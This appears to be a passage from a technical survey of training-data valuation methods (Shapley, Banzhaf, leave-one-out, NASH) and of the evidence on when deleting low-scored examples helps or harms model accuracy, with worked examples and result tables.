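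f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

The algorithm computes the kernel once for all the data. For each subset, it solves this equation with the relevant rows and columns of the kernel instead of training a model. On 500 training examples, the rank correlation between its scores and Shapley values from actual fine-tuning was 0.53 to 0.73 across the four datasets, compared with 0.32 to 0.58 for Gradient Shapley.

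Wang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scored examples 10% at a time and retrained. Accuracy rose on MR, MRPC and RTE but not on SST-2, and it held up better than when they chose deletions using influence functions or two other methods based on gradients or stored representations. The evidence for cleansing is weaker than it looks because they define the utility as accuracy on the test set and also report the removal results as test accuracy, so the gains were probably measured on the same examples used to compute the scores. In a separate selection test on MR, they measured accuracy on held-out data. Keeping the top 10% by FreeShap raised accuracy by 22 points over the untrained model, compared with 15 points for a random 10%. When they kept only 2%, random choice did slightly better.

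### The analyst's choices

Even with unlimited computing time and validation data, the scores would still depend on how the analyst defines the utility. Diehl and Wilson pointed this out in a workshop paper, *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation* (2025), and measured it in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025). They studied three choices that do not change the model trained on the full dataset.

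The analyst must decide what to do with very small subsets. An ordinary linear regression with 100 features has no unique solution for fewer than 100 examples, so the analyst might penalize large weights or treat the model as untrained on such subsets. One data valuation package ignores subsets of fewer than five examples by default. Diehl and Wilson tried every minimum subset size up to 10% of the dataset.

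For regression, the analyst can use the mean squared error or its square root. Both rank models identically but weight improvements differently. Suppose one example lowers a poor model's mean squared error from 100 to 81, and another lowers a good model's from 9 to 4. The first improvement is almost four times as large in mean squared error, but both improvements equal 1 after taking square roots.

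For classification, the analyst can decide how much worse a false alarm is than a missed case. Diehl and Wilson varied the penalty for false alarms from 1 to 1.5 times the credit for correct detections.

They ran these tests on three classification and two regression datasets. To compare payments, they scaled the Shapley values so that the average example received one unit. On a credit dataset, changing the cut-off for small subsets moved the median example's payment by about 5 units, and some by 15. Shapley rankings shifted much more than rankings based on Banzhaf values, which give small subsets almost no weight. The other two choices affected both rankings about equally.

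Cleansing depends more on rankings than on payments, and the effect on rankings was smaller. If a rule deletes the lowest-scored 10% of examples, each choice changed whether the rule would delete an example for 2% to 5% of all examples. In a training set of 1,000, that is 20 to 50 examples, while the rule deletes 100.

LOO avoids two of the three problems. It uses no small subsets, and its ranking depends only on the order of the utilities V(D without z), which taking a square root doesn't change. The ranking still depends on the penalty for false alarms.

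Preprocessing can also change the rankings. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, removed some of the values from nine tables of data and filled the gaps in 12 ways. On a contraceptive-use dataset with 30% of values missing, Kendall's tau was 0.32 between the Shapley rankings computed after dropping the incomplete columns and those computed after predicting the missing values from the other columns. Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the two models see different inputs, and some may be sampling error, since even two estimates from identical data would not match exactly. LOO and Banzhaf rankings also changed with the method of filling gaps.

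A cautious developer can recompute the scores under several reasonable choices and delete only the examples that rank in the lowest tenth every time. For any one of Diehl and Wilson's three choices, this would still delete at least half as many examples as the original rule.

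## On what data does removal raise held-out accuracy?

Removal helps most when a sizeable part of the training data clearly harms accuracy, because the gain is then larger than the noise in the scores. The strongest evidence comes from training sets with many wrong labels and from those that represent a different population from the one the model will be used on.

### Clean examples mixed with bad ones

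In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley values pick the best data from one kind of mixed-quality dataset, even though they can do no better than chance when nothing restricts the utility. Suppose a training set has k clean examples and some bad ones, such as examples with wrong labels. Let j be any clean example, i any bad one, and S any subset that contains neither. The theorem requires that, for every such choice,

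V(S ∪ {i}) ≤ V(S ∪ {j})

If swapping a bad example for a clean one never lowers the utility, the k examples with the highest Shapley values form the best training set of size k.

The proof starts from the difference between the two examples' Shapley values, which is

φ(j) − φ(i) = (1/(n − 1)) Σ [V(S ∪ {j}) − V(S ∪ {i})] / C(n − 2, |S|)

The sum runs over every subset S that contains neither i nor j. No term is negative, so every clean example scores at least as high as every bad one, and the top k are the clean examples, apart from ties. No other set of k examples has higher utility than the clean set. Any other set contains some bad examples and lacks the same number of clean ones, and swapping one of its bad examples for a missing clean one does not lower the utility. Repeating this until no bad examples remain produces the clean set.

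The same reasoning applies to LOO scores, because LOO(j) − LOO(i) equals V(D without i) − V(D without j). This is the term of the sum with the largest S, so it cannot be negative either. LOO scores tie whenever swapping i and j makes no difference with all the other examples present, while Shapley values tie only if the swap makes no difference for any subset S. In the game with two harmful duplicates, the theorem's condition holds and LOO ranks the good example first, with a score of 0.3 against 0 for each duplicate. A developer who knew that only one example was clean could find it with either score, even though no LOO score is negative.

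The theorem compares sets of the same size, so it does not show that training on the clean examples alone gives higher accuracy than training on the full set. If every clean example added two points of accuracy and every bad one added one point, the theorem's condition would hold, but deleting the bad examples would lower accuracy. For removal to help, adding the bad examples to the clean ones must also lower accuracy.

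Wang and colleagues tested the idea by flipping labels in seven datasets, each with 200 training examples and 2,000 validation examples. They estimated Shapley values for a logistic regression from 40,000 sampled utilities, then trained models on the top-ranked examples at each subset size. For comparison, they recorded the average and highest utility among 50,000 random subsets of each size.

With clean labels, the subsets chosen by Shapley score were only slightly better than the average random subset, and sometimes worse. They were far below the best of the 50,000 random subsets. When many labels were flipped, the Shapley subsets matched or beat the best random subset. Results were similar with a small neural network.

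The experiment measured performance on the same validation set used to compute the scores, so it is not evidence about held-out accuracy. Overfitting was probably modest, since there were ten validation examples for every training example. The best random subset was also chosen on that validation set, as the best of 50,000, so it had the same advantage. The experiment compared against random subsets of equal size, not the full training set, so it tests selection rather than whether removal helps.

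*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* also reports that Shapley selection improves as the share of wrong labels rises. Its method, NASH, uses a separate Shapley value for each component of the utility and did better than ordinary Shapley values on the noisy data too. The paper's explanation is that a corrupted example probably harms predictions for all the validation examples, so all its separate values are low.

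Wang and colleagues also propose a way to predict whether a Shapley ranking will work on a given dataset. Shapley selection is optimal when utility is an increasing function of a sum of fixed values, one per training example, so they fit a function of this kind to the utilities already computed for the Shapley estimate. They tested this on 200 noisy versions of each dataset, with between 0 and 50% of the labels flipped. Shapley selections came close to the best subsets found when the function fitted the utilities closely, but results varied widely when it fitted poorly. Noisy data tend to fit well because two overlapping subsets usually contain similar amounts of bad data and so have similar utilities. The check requires no extra runs of the model under study, but Wang and colleagues warn that it is less reliable for comparing datasets from different domains.

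### Training data from a different population

Ghorbani and Zou tested whether they could use Shapley values to adapt a training set to new data from a different population. They computed the values using performance on a sample of the new data, deleted every training example with a negative value, and retrained, weighting each remaining example's loss in proportion to its value. They measured accuracy on a separate sample of the new data.

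| Task | Training data | New data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise seven kinds of skin lesion | 1,155 pictures from a Google image search | Clinical images labelled by experts | 29.6% | 37.8% |
| Classify gender from face photographs | Collection with 21% women and 5% Black people | Collection balanced by sex and skin colour | 84.1% | 91.5% |
| Tag veterinary notes with diseases | Notes from a university | Notes from a private practice | 87.5% | 90.1% |

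The skin lesion and gender test sets had 400 images each. The gains are about 2.5 and 3.2 standard errors, even if we treat the before and after measurements as independent, so they are probably not due to chance. Accuracy also rose when Ghorbani and Zou adapted a model from one collection of handwritten digits to another, and a spam filter from email to text messages.

These experiments combine deletion with reweighting, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from deletion. In the gender task, every image with a negative value showed a man, and the most valuable fifth showed women. Reweighting alone would therefore have shifted the training data toward women, and deletion may have added little.

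The experiments also don't test the obvious alternative of adding the 400 expert-labelled images, which Ghorbani and Zou used to score the skin-lesion pictures, to the training set. Adding 400 reliable images of the right kind to 1,155 unreliable ones from the web might help more than any deletion.

Deletions that raise accuracy on one kind of data can lower it on another. *An initial game-theoretic assessment of enhanced tissue preparation and imaging protocols* calculated Shapley values for slides used to train a model that predicts gene activity from the appearance of tissue. Laboratories had prepared some slides with a traditional protocol and others with an enhanced one. When the validation slide was enhanced, the enhanced training slides generally had positive values, and the traditional ones had negative values more often. When the validation slide was traditional, the traditional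 training slides had higher values. A developer who deleted the slides with negative values for one protocol could lose the most useful ones for the other.

### Medical data

Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, used chest X-rays labeled by software that searched the written reports. They trained a logistic regression to detect pneumonia from image features extracted by a pretrained neural network. They trained on 2,000 images, validated on 500 and tested on 610. They deleted training images 1% at a time, starting with the lowest Shapley values, and retrained after each step.

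Deleting images by Shapley value raised test accuracy and recall, the share of pneumonia cases that the model finds. Deleting by LOO score or at random had little effect. Evans, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Data Valuation with Gradient Similarity*, put the accuracy gain at more than 15% after about 20% of the data was deleted. The results were similar with features from another network, with a small neural network as the classifier, and with different validation and test images. LOO may have done badly because accuracy on 500 validation images is a coarse utility.

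Three radiologists then relabelled 300 of the training images without seeing the original labels or the scores. By majority vote, 65 of the 100 lowest-valued images had a wrong label, compared with 20 of 100 randomly chosen ones. Fifty-two of those 65 images were labelled "no pneumonia", and 50 of the 52 showed abnormal opacity in the lungs.

Part of the gain may come from offsetting class imbalance rather than from removing wrong labels. Pneumonia made up 10% of the training set but half of the validation and test sets. A model trained on such data tends to predict pneumonia too rarely for a balanced test, so making it predict pneumonia more often can raise accuracy and recall. Deleting "no pneumonia" images that resemble pneumonia does this even if their labels are correct. Tang and colleagues did not test a simpler correction, such as giving pneumonia cases more weight in training. The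 test labels also came from the same software, so part of the gain is better agreement with labels that are often wrong.

The radiologists also found that 22 of the 100 most valuable images were mislabelled. All 22 were labelled "pneumonia" but showed some other abnormality, which made them useful in a training set with few real pneumonia cases. If "bad" simply means mislabelled, these images violate the condition of the mixed-quality theorem. Deleting every mislabelled image from this dataset could have removed some of its most useful examples.

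Low scores can also mark unusual patients with correct labels. *Data analysis with Shapley values for automatic subject selection* computed Shapley values for people with mild cognitive impairment, which sometimes develops into Alzheimer's disease. Among those whose condition stayed stable, people without a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's had higher Shapley values from a logistic regression. Removing the lowest-valued examples would therefore tend to remove carriers who remained stable, and a model trained without them may overestimate the risk for carriers.

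Evans and colleagues filtered more than 700,000 measurements of how drugs and genetic changes affect gene activity in cells, a collection known to be noisy. They train one model on a trusted dataset and, at each step, compare the direction in which each candidate example would move the parameters with the direction in which the trusted data would move them. An example's score is the average similarity over training, which is neither a LOO score nor a Shapley value. Filtering by this score gave models as good as or better than those from the usual filter, which keeps a measurement only if repeated experiments agree. The scores need only one training run, so the method is practical at this scale.

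### Labels from people and from the web

Most tests of cleansing use labels that researchers have flipped at random, but human errors are less random. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N are sets of small photographs with real human errors, made by paid online workers who relabelled the images. *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025) describes the versions of both datasets. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10N image. The share of wrong labels is 9% with a majority vote, 17% with one worker's labels, and 40% with the worst label for each image. CIFAR-100N has 100 classes, and 40% of its labels are wrong. Both datasets have 50,000 training images and 10,000 correctly labelled test images.

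Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, deleted suspect examples from these datasets and retrained. Their method uses gradients, as influence functions do, but does not estimate LOO scores or Shapley values. For each example, it measures which parameters the loss gradient would change most, ignoring the gradient's overall size. It then gives the example the label of the most similar other class and measures again. If the new pattern of parameters fits the new class better than the old pattern fitted the original class, the method flags the example. The method uses no validation set, so the results cannot come from overfitting one.

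The next table gives their results for a pretrained image model, averaged over five runs. The share of wrong labels left can be calculated from the number of deleted examples and the share of those that had wrong labels. CIFAR-10H is another set of human labels for CIFAR-10 images, and Food-101N has food photographs with labels from web pages.

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Deleted | Wrong labels left | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After random deletion |
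|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10H, one worker | 5% | 1.4% | 4% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9% | 5.2% | 4% | 94.6% | 96.3% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 17% | 12.3% | 6% | 91.0% | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst label | 40% | 29.8% | 16% | 72.1% | 89.1% | 73.0% |
| Food-101N, web labels | 18% | 14.2% | 9% | 80.3% | 82.2% | 79.9% |
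| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 20.6% | 26% | 68.9% | 75.7% | 68.9% |

The accuracy gain from removal on CIFAR-10 images grows with the share of wrong labels, from zero with correct labels to 17 points. Deleting the same number of examples at random changes accuracy by less than a point, so the gain depends on which examples are removed. CIFAR-100N gains much less than the worst version of CIFAR-10N, although both start with 40% wrong labels, because the method finds only about half of the errors in CIFAR-100N. About a third of the wrong labels in CIFAR-100N name a closely related class, such as another kind of tree, and Li and colleagues found 28% of these errors, compared with 54% of the rest.

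Random label errors are much easier to clean up than human ones. When Li and colleagues randomly corrupted 20% of CIFAR-10 labels, deletion raised accuracy from 90.6% to 98.1%, almost as high as with correct labels. When they used one worker's labels, 17% of which were wrong, accuracy before deletion was about the same but rose to only 95.6%. With 60% random errors, deletion raised accuracy from 48.1% to 94.7%. Experiments with random errors therefore probably overstate how much deletion helps with human errors.

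These gains also depend on how long the model trains. Li and colleagues trained for 40 epochs, well past the peak in test accuracy, so the models had learned nearly all the wrong labels. A developer who stopped near the peak would start from higher accuracy and have less to gain from deletion.

Removing examples by influence score can also raise accuracy when some training labels are flipped. *Attributing Data for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) adapts these scores to a training method that looks for parameters where the loss stays low even after small changes. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, deletion by these scores raised test accuracy by about six points at a removal rate of 25%, while random deletion gave unstable results. But influence scores may work less well once a model has learned the wrong labels. Li and colleagues tested self-influence, an example's estimated effect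 on its own loss, on the worst version of CIFAR-10N. It ranked a wrong label above a right one only 75% of the time, compared with 97% for their own method. Self-influence depends on the example's gradient, which shrinks as the model learns the label, and ordinary influence scores contain the same gradient.

### Filtering by loss

The simplest alternative to these scores is to delete the examples on which the model has the highest loss. Li and colleagues compared this with their own method on 11 noisy datasets, including all the noisy ones in the table, and deleted as many high-loss examples as their method had flagged. They also tested confident learning, which trains models on parts of the data and flags an example if models trained without it give its label a low probability. Confident learning determines how many examples to delete, and it deleted up to 2.8 times as many as their method.

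| Deletion rule | Deleted examples with wrong labels | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | – | 77.3% |
| Highest loss | 75% | 85.8% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 94% | 90.2% |
| Confident learning | 85% | 90.3% |

Filtering by loss achieved about two thirds of the gain from the better methods, even though the loss came from models that had already learned nearly all their wrong labels. The loss identifies wrong labels much better early in training. On the worst version of CIFAR-10N, it ranked a wrong label above a right one 98% of the time after two epochs, but only 76% of the time after 40. The early loss was slightly better at this than Li and colleagues' method on the final model, so a developer who can save an early copy of the model may not need a more complex method.

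*Step-E* (2025) removes high-loss examples in stages during training. On CIFAR-100N, this raised test accuracy by more than seven points over standard training and did better than removing them only once. Li and colleagues gained a similar 6.8 points on this dataset, though the training set-ups may differ.

### Reweighting and relabelling

Deleting an example is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Lowering its weight instead keeps some of its useful information, which helps when the score is uncertain. Ghorbani and Zou's adaptation experiments do not show whether reweighting works better than deletion, because they always combined the two. Testing deletion alone, reweighting alone and both, with the same Shapley values, would take only three training runs per task.

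Relabelling keeps the input and replaces the label, but it needs more accurate detection than deletion does. Deleting a correctly labelled example only loses that example, while relabelling it creates a new error. With more than two classes, the method must also guess the right label. Across the datasets where Li and colleagues knew the true classes, their method proposed the correct label for a median of 73% of mislabelled examples. If this rate held for 100 flagged examples, 94 of them mislabelled, relabelling would produce about 69 correct labels and 31 wrong ones. Their retraining experiments deleted the flagged examples instead.

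People can supply better labels, but their time is limited, so Karlaš and colleagues use Shapley values to decide which labels to check first. People could correct as many of the lowest-scored examples as they have time to check, and the developer could delete the rest of those examples.

Neither deletion nor relabelling helped on the Google Play data in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, perhaps partly because many of the flagged labels were right. A model trained only on the apps that all three detectors flagged had an AUC of 0.25 on the test set, so it usually ranked apps in the wrong order. The study treats this as a sign of systematic label errors. However, two of the detectors flag apps whose labels contradict what their neighbours or a classifier would predict, so the flagged apps would show a reversed pattern even if all their labels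 were correct.

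## When does removal fail or lower accuracy?

Deletion can fail to improve accuracy because the scores do not contain enough information to distinguish helpful deletions from harmful ones. It can also lower accuracy by removing the last examples of a particular type of case. Both problems can occur even when the data is clean and the scores are computed exactly.

### Two utilities with the same Shapley values

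In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a developer who knows only the n Shapley values can't pick the better of two training subsets, S₁ and S₂, more reliably than by tossing a coin. They judge a decision rule, which may be randomized, by two rates: its lowest chance of being right over all utility functions where S₁ is at least as good, and its lowest chance over all utility functions where S₂ is better. The two rates add up to at most 1 for every rule, and a coin toss that ignores the Shapley values already reaches 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

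Their example is the three-client case above, where clients 1 and 2 hold the same data from sources A and B and client 3 holds data from C. For comparison, suppose instead that each client holds data from a different source:

| Subset | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V, separate sources | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| V, clients 1 and 2 share data | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

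Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both rows. With separate sources, {1,2} and {1,3} are equally good, but when clients 1 and 2 have the same data, {1,3} is better. If clients 1 and 3 had the same data instead, the values would still be 1/3 each, but {1,2} would be better. A developer therefore can't tell from the values alone which pair to choose.

The lower row equals the upper row plus a bonus of 1/3 for every subset that contains exactly one of clients 1 and 2. In a random order of arrival, the first of the two to arrive gains 1/3 and the second loses 1/3. Each comes first half the time, so the bonus doesn't change either client's average. The general proof adds the same kind of bonus for any group of two or more examples and makes it large enough to reverse the order of S₁ and S₂. Many such changes are possible because the Shapley calculation reduces many utilities to a few scores.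 With 20 training examples, it turns 1,048,575 utilities into 20 scores.

Given the same scores, a rule returns "S₂ is better" with the same probability p in both situations. It is therefore right with probability p in one and 1 − p in the other, which gives the limit on the two rates.

### How far the result applies to leave-one-out

Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to other semivalues, including LOO and Banzhaf, for any two different subsets that are neither empty nor the full set. This is too broad for LOO, because LOO(z) is V(D) minus V(D without z), so LOO scores correctly rank all the sets that lack exactly one example. In the table, the clients' LOO scores are 1/3 each with separate sources but 0, 0 and 1/3 with shared data, so they distinguish the two situations.

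The extension holds when at least one of the two subsets lacks two or more examples, because no LOO score depends on the utility of such a subset. LOO therefore always identifies the best single deletion, but without further assumptions it guarantees nothing about removing several examples together. Shapley values are not guaranteed to identify even the best single deletion. For example, when clients 1 and 2 share data, deleting client 1 does not reduce utility and deleting client 3 reduces it by 1/3, yet clients 1 and 3 have equal Shapley values.

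### How much the worst case matters

The theorem takes the lowest success rate over all possible utilities, including those that no learning algorithm produces. Because of these, a rule could choose correctly for every model ever trained and still total no more than 1.

The proof also allows utilities outside the range of accuracy, because it sets no limit on the size of the bonus. Suppose that client 1 has a Shapley value of 1, the other two have 0, and V(none) is 0. If V must lie between 0 and 1, client 1 has to add exactly 1 to every subset of the other clients. V is then 1 for every subset with client 1 and 0 for every subset without it, so the Shapley values determine V completely. Shapley values can still fail when V is limited to this range, however, since all the utilities in the table above lie within it.

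*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* objects more broadly that utilities in machine learning come from real datasets and learning algorithms, so a negative result about arbitrary functions need not apply to them. The label-flipping experiment supports this objection, since Shapley values chose good subsets there once many labels were wrong. Shapley values mislead less often than the theorem suggests, but its simplest example depends on redundancy, such as two clients with overlapping data, which is common in real training sets.

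### Checking whether a ranking can be trusted

As noted earlier, Shapley selection is optimal for utilities of the form

V(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ)

where the sum runs over the examples in S, each with a fixed weight wᵢ, and f is increasing. With separate sources, the three clients fit this form with equal weights. With shared data, no weights work. Client 2 alone is better than client 3 alone, so w₂ would have to exceed w₃, but {1,3} is better than {1,2}, so w₃ would have to exceed w₂.

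To check whether a ranking will work, Wang and colleagues fit this form to 32,000 of their 40,000 sampled utilities and measure the error on the other 8,000. The normalised residual is

residual = mean of (V(S) − fitted V(S))² / variance of V(S)

A residual of 0 means a perfect fit, and a residual of 1 means the fit is no better than always predicting the average utility. Shapley values can still rank examples well when the residual is high, because they can also choose examples well for utilities that lack this form.

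They also prove that the fit must be reasonably good when similar subsets have similar utilities. Let S′ be a copy of S in which each training example switches in or out with probability (1 − ρ)/2, and let c be the correlation between V(S) and V(S′). The best possible residual is then at most (1 − c)/(1 − ρ²). Since c is at most ρ, its value when V is a plain sum of weights, this limit is never below 1/(1 + ρ), or 0.77 when ρ is 0.3. That is too loose to guarantee a reliable ranking, so a developer has to measure the residual itself.

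For cleansing, the developer should measure the residual on nearly complete training sets. Wang and colleagues define it over uniformly random subsets, which contain about half the data on average. A function could fit those subsets closely and still miss the effect of deleting the last few copies of an example.

### Scoring each validation example separately

The form f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ) suits a single validation example better than a whole validation set. Wang and colleagues give the case of a kernel classifier, which weights each training example's label by the example's similarity to the new case. For one validation example, wᵢ is training example i's similarity to it, with a plus sign if their labels match and a minus sign if they differ. The prediction is correct when the total is at least zero. These weights change from one validation example to another, so usually no single set of weights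 fits the average over many.

NASH, the method in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, is based on this difference. It treats the correctness of each validation prediction as a separate utility of 0 or 1 and computes a Shapley value for each pair of training and validation examples. This needs no extra training runs because every trained model already makes predictions for the whole validation set.

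The theory behind using summed Shapley values to compare training subsets assumes that a training example is consistently good or consistently bad for a given validation example. A good one may turn a wrong prediction into a right one but never the reverse. In a test with logistic regression on wind data, no training example broke this rule in more than 0.16% of its sampled marginal contributions. This rate is low partly because adding one example seldom changes a given prediction. If the assumption holds, the Shapley values for a validation example have a higher sum, on average, in subsets that get it right than in subsets that get it wrong, so a threshold on the sum can separate most of them.

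Simply averaging these separate values over the validation examples would give back the ordinary Shapley value. NASH instead looks for the subset M that maximises

−Σ exp(−λ φᵥ(M))

where the sum runs over the validation examples v, φᵥ(M) is the total Shapley value of M for v, and λ is a setting. The exponential flattens as φᵥ(M) grows, so further credit for a validation example that M already handles counts for little. With λ = 1, and one validation example from each source, the clients who share data come out as follows:

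| Subset | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Ordinary Shapley total | NASH objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | −1.74 |
| {1,3} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | −1.58 |

Ordinary Shapley values score the pairs equally, but NASH scores the better pair higher. It builds the subset greedily, and choosing 10,000 of 20,000 training examples with 5,000 validation examples took about 53 seconds, not counting the time to compute the Shapley values.

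The paper tests NASH with logistic regression on three tabular datasets and with the language models BERT and Llama-2-7B on three text tasks. At every subset size, NASH gave higher accuracy than random selection and ordinary Shapley values, which sometimes did worse than random. NASH also improved the results of other semivalues, though it worked less well with LOO scores than with Shapley or Banzhaf values. The curves show validation accuracy, so the gains on new data may be smaller. They also compare subsets of equal size, so it remains open whether deleting the examples NASH leaves out would give higher accuracy than training on all the data.

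### Losing coverage

*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* describes the duplicate problem above in terms of modes, groups of training examples that are interchangeable to the learner. The model loses ρ for each mode with no training example. As with duplicates, every LOO score is zero if each mode has at least two examples, and the Shapley value of an example in a mode of size m is ρ/m. When all modes have the same size and the same ρ, ranking by either score amounts to a random order.

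Keeping k examples at random from a large set of r equal modes covers about

r × (1 − (1 − 1/r)ᵏ)

modes on average, so ten examples from ten modes cover about 6.5.

Deleting fewer examples is safer, as with the duplicate groups, but it can still remove small modes. If a developer deletes a random 20% of the data, a mode with five examples loses all of them about 0.03% of the time, a mode with two examples 4% of the time, and a mode with one example 20% of the time. Large modes are at risk only if the ranking puts most of their examples near the bottom.

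Real scores tend to group similar examples together. One of the paper's experiments selects an average of one image per class and trains a linear classifier on those images' features from a pretrained vision transformer. It computes nearest-neighbour Shapley values on a validation set and measures accuracy on separate test images.

| Selection rule | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 classes covered | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 classes covered |
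|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.1% | 6.3 of 10 | 26.5% | 64.0 of 100 |
| Highest Shapley values | 43.3% | 5.3 of 10 | 24.5% | 60.3 of 100 |
| Highest Shapley values within each class | 68.2% | 10 of 10 | 36.3% | 100 of 100 |
| Greedy coverage | 77.9% | 9.0 of 10 | 39.1% | 76.7 of 100 |

Selecting the images with the highest values overall gave lower accuracy than selecting at random. Selecting the same number of highest-valued images from each class restored much of the accuracy. Greedy coverage, which picks images so that every image in the dataset is similar to at least one chosen image, did better still. But when images were scored by how typical they are of their class, class balancing beat greedy coverage by 8 to 17 percentage points on three of four datasets and tied with it on the fourth.

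Class balancing works when the classes match the modes of the data. In the paper's CIFAR-100 experiment, the selection rules used only the 20 broad category labels, but the test covered all 100 classes. Picking the most typical images, balanced across the broad categories, gave 24.0% accuracy, while greedy coverage within each broad category gave 41.9%.

Both remedies can fail when the model's features don't separate the groups that matter. The Waterbirds photographs show land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, and the pretrained network mostly groups them by background. With 20 images, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations was 36% for random choice, 43% with balanced bird labels and only 21% to 23% for the coverage methods. Balancing all four combinations gave 67%, but a developer would need to know them in advance.

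These experiments keep only a tiny part of the data, so they do not show that deleting the lowest-scored 5% of a training set would lower accuracy.

### Why large clusters go first

Brajovic and colleagues show that deleting examples by Shapley or Banzhaf ranking can remove a whole cluster while redundant examples remain elsewhere. Their model is like the one with modes, except that the clusters differ in size. If cluster k has nₖ examples and is worth uₖ, each of its examples has a Shapley value of uₖ/nₖ and a Banzhaf value of uₖ/2^(nₖ−1).

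Take eight examples in four clusters, each worth a quarter of the accuracy:

| Cluster | Examples | LOO score | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A developer who deletes examples in increasing order of Shapley or Banzhaf value removes all three members of cluster 1 first, and the third deletion lowers accuracy by a quarter. The developer could delete four examples without losing accuracy by leaving one in each cluster. Recomputing the Shapley values after every deletion achieves this, because the last member of a cluster then has a value of 1/4 and redundant examples have lower values.

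No score in the table is negative, so a rule that deletes only examples with negative scores would delete nothing. The bias matters when a developer deletes a fixed share of the examples. The bias also depends on the validation data. If each cluster makes up the same proportion of the validation set as of the training set, every example has the same Shapley value and the order of deletion is arbitrary.

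This bias may explain why, in their CIFAR-10 experiment, a ranking estimated from 10,000 models did worse than one estimated from 1,000 after half the images were removed. A more precise estimate would reflect the bias more closely.

Brajovic and colleagues also propose a remedy. They estimate how much each training example influences each validation example, then choose the subset with the largest total influence after subtracting a penalty wherever the subset's influence on a single validation example exceeds a cap. Like NASH, the method stops rewarding examples for helping with cases that the subset already handles. They tested it on six datasets, each with 1,000 examples for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing, over 25 runs. The table shows their test accuracies averaged over the six datasets.

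| Share of data kept | Random | Highest Banzhaf values | Capped influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 78% | 75% | 79% |
| 10% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| 5% | 66% | 60% | 74% |

Banzhaf selection was worse than random choice on average, while capped influence was better, and its lead grew as more data was removed. The lead was only about one point at 30% removal, so the cap matters mainly when more of the data is removed.

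### Class balance and minority groups

Deleting even a moderate share of the training examples can distort a dataset. Naggita and LaChance deleted the lowest-scored 20% from nine tabular datasets, using several scoring methods and ways of filling in missing values. Class balance got worse on most of the datasets. Deleting high-scored examples did not generally have this effect.

In a dataset that records whether climate simulations crashed, 91.3% of the simulations succeeded. Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley and Gradient Shapley both generally gave the failures lower values, probably for the same reason as with the uncommon example p. Adding a failure to a small training set can easily lose more correct predictions on successes than it gains on failures. By contrast, deleting the examples that LOO scored lowest improved the balance between classes, and Class-wise Shapley kept the balance roughly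 steady.

Deleting low-scored examples can lower accuracy by unbalancing the classes. Naggita and LaChance used Gradient Shapley with a logistic regression to score 1,600 records of handwritten digits, with each digit making up about 10% of the data. After they deleted the lowest-scored 20%, the digit 5 made up 0.2% of the remaining records and the digit 4 made up 3.3%. About three 5s remained out of some 160, so nearly half of the 320 deletions were 5s. Accuracy fell, even though they measured it on the same 400 records they had used for scoring, which should have favoured the deletions.

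Removal can also shrink groups of people in the data. In a dataset of German credit applicants, deleting examples that either Shapley method scored low tended to reduce the share of women relative to men, while LOO generally had a smaller effect. In a survey about contraception, Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley often gave lower values to women with many children, who were rare in the data. Deletion also typically did not reduce the gaps in error rates between groups of credit applicants. Class-wise Shapley does not solve this, because it can still give different values to different groups within a class.

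A developer can catch most of these problems by comparing the share and validation accuracy of each class and group before and after deletion. Limiting the number of deletions per class prevents what happened to the 5s, but it can also leave errors in classes that contain more of them.

### Rare examples that look like errors

Some useful examples are the only ones of their kind. Researchers often identify them by memorisation, which means that a model predicts an example's label correctly if it trained on that example and usually gets it wrong if it did not. Mislabelled examples can be memorised in the same way, so this measure alone cannot distinguish them from rare, correctly labelled ones.

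In 2020, Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorised training images lowered the test accuracy of image classifiers. They trained thousands of networks on random subsets of the data and found that some memorised images mattered mainly for a few similar-looking test images. This supported Feldman's earlier theory that a model must memorise some examples to do well when the data contains many rare kinds of example.

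Validation-based scores can miss the value of training examples of rare cases. Suppose one kind of case makes up 0.1% of the population and has one training example. A validation set of 1,000 contains no such case 37% of the time. The example's score then depends only on its effect on other kinds of case, where it is likely to do nothing or slight harm. With 20 such kinds, about seven would be missing from the validation set, and deleting their training examples would lower accuracy by up to 0.7 percentage points. A validation set of 5,000 would miss a given kind less than 1% of the time.

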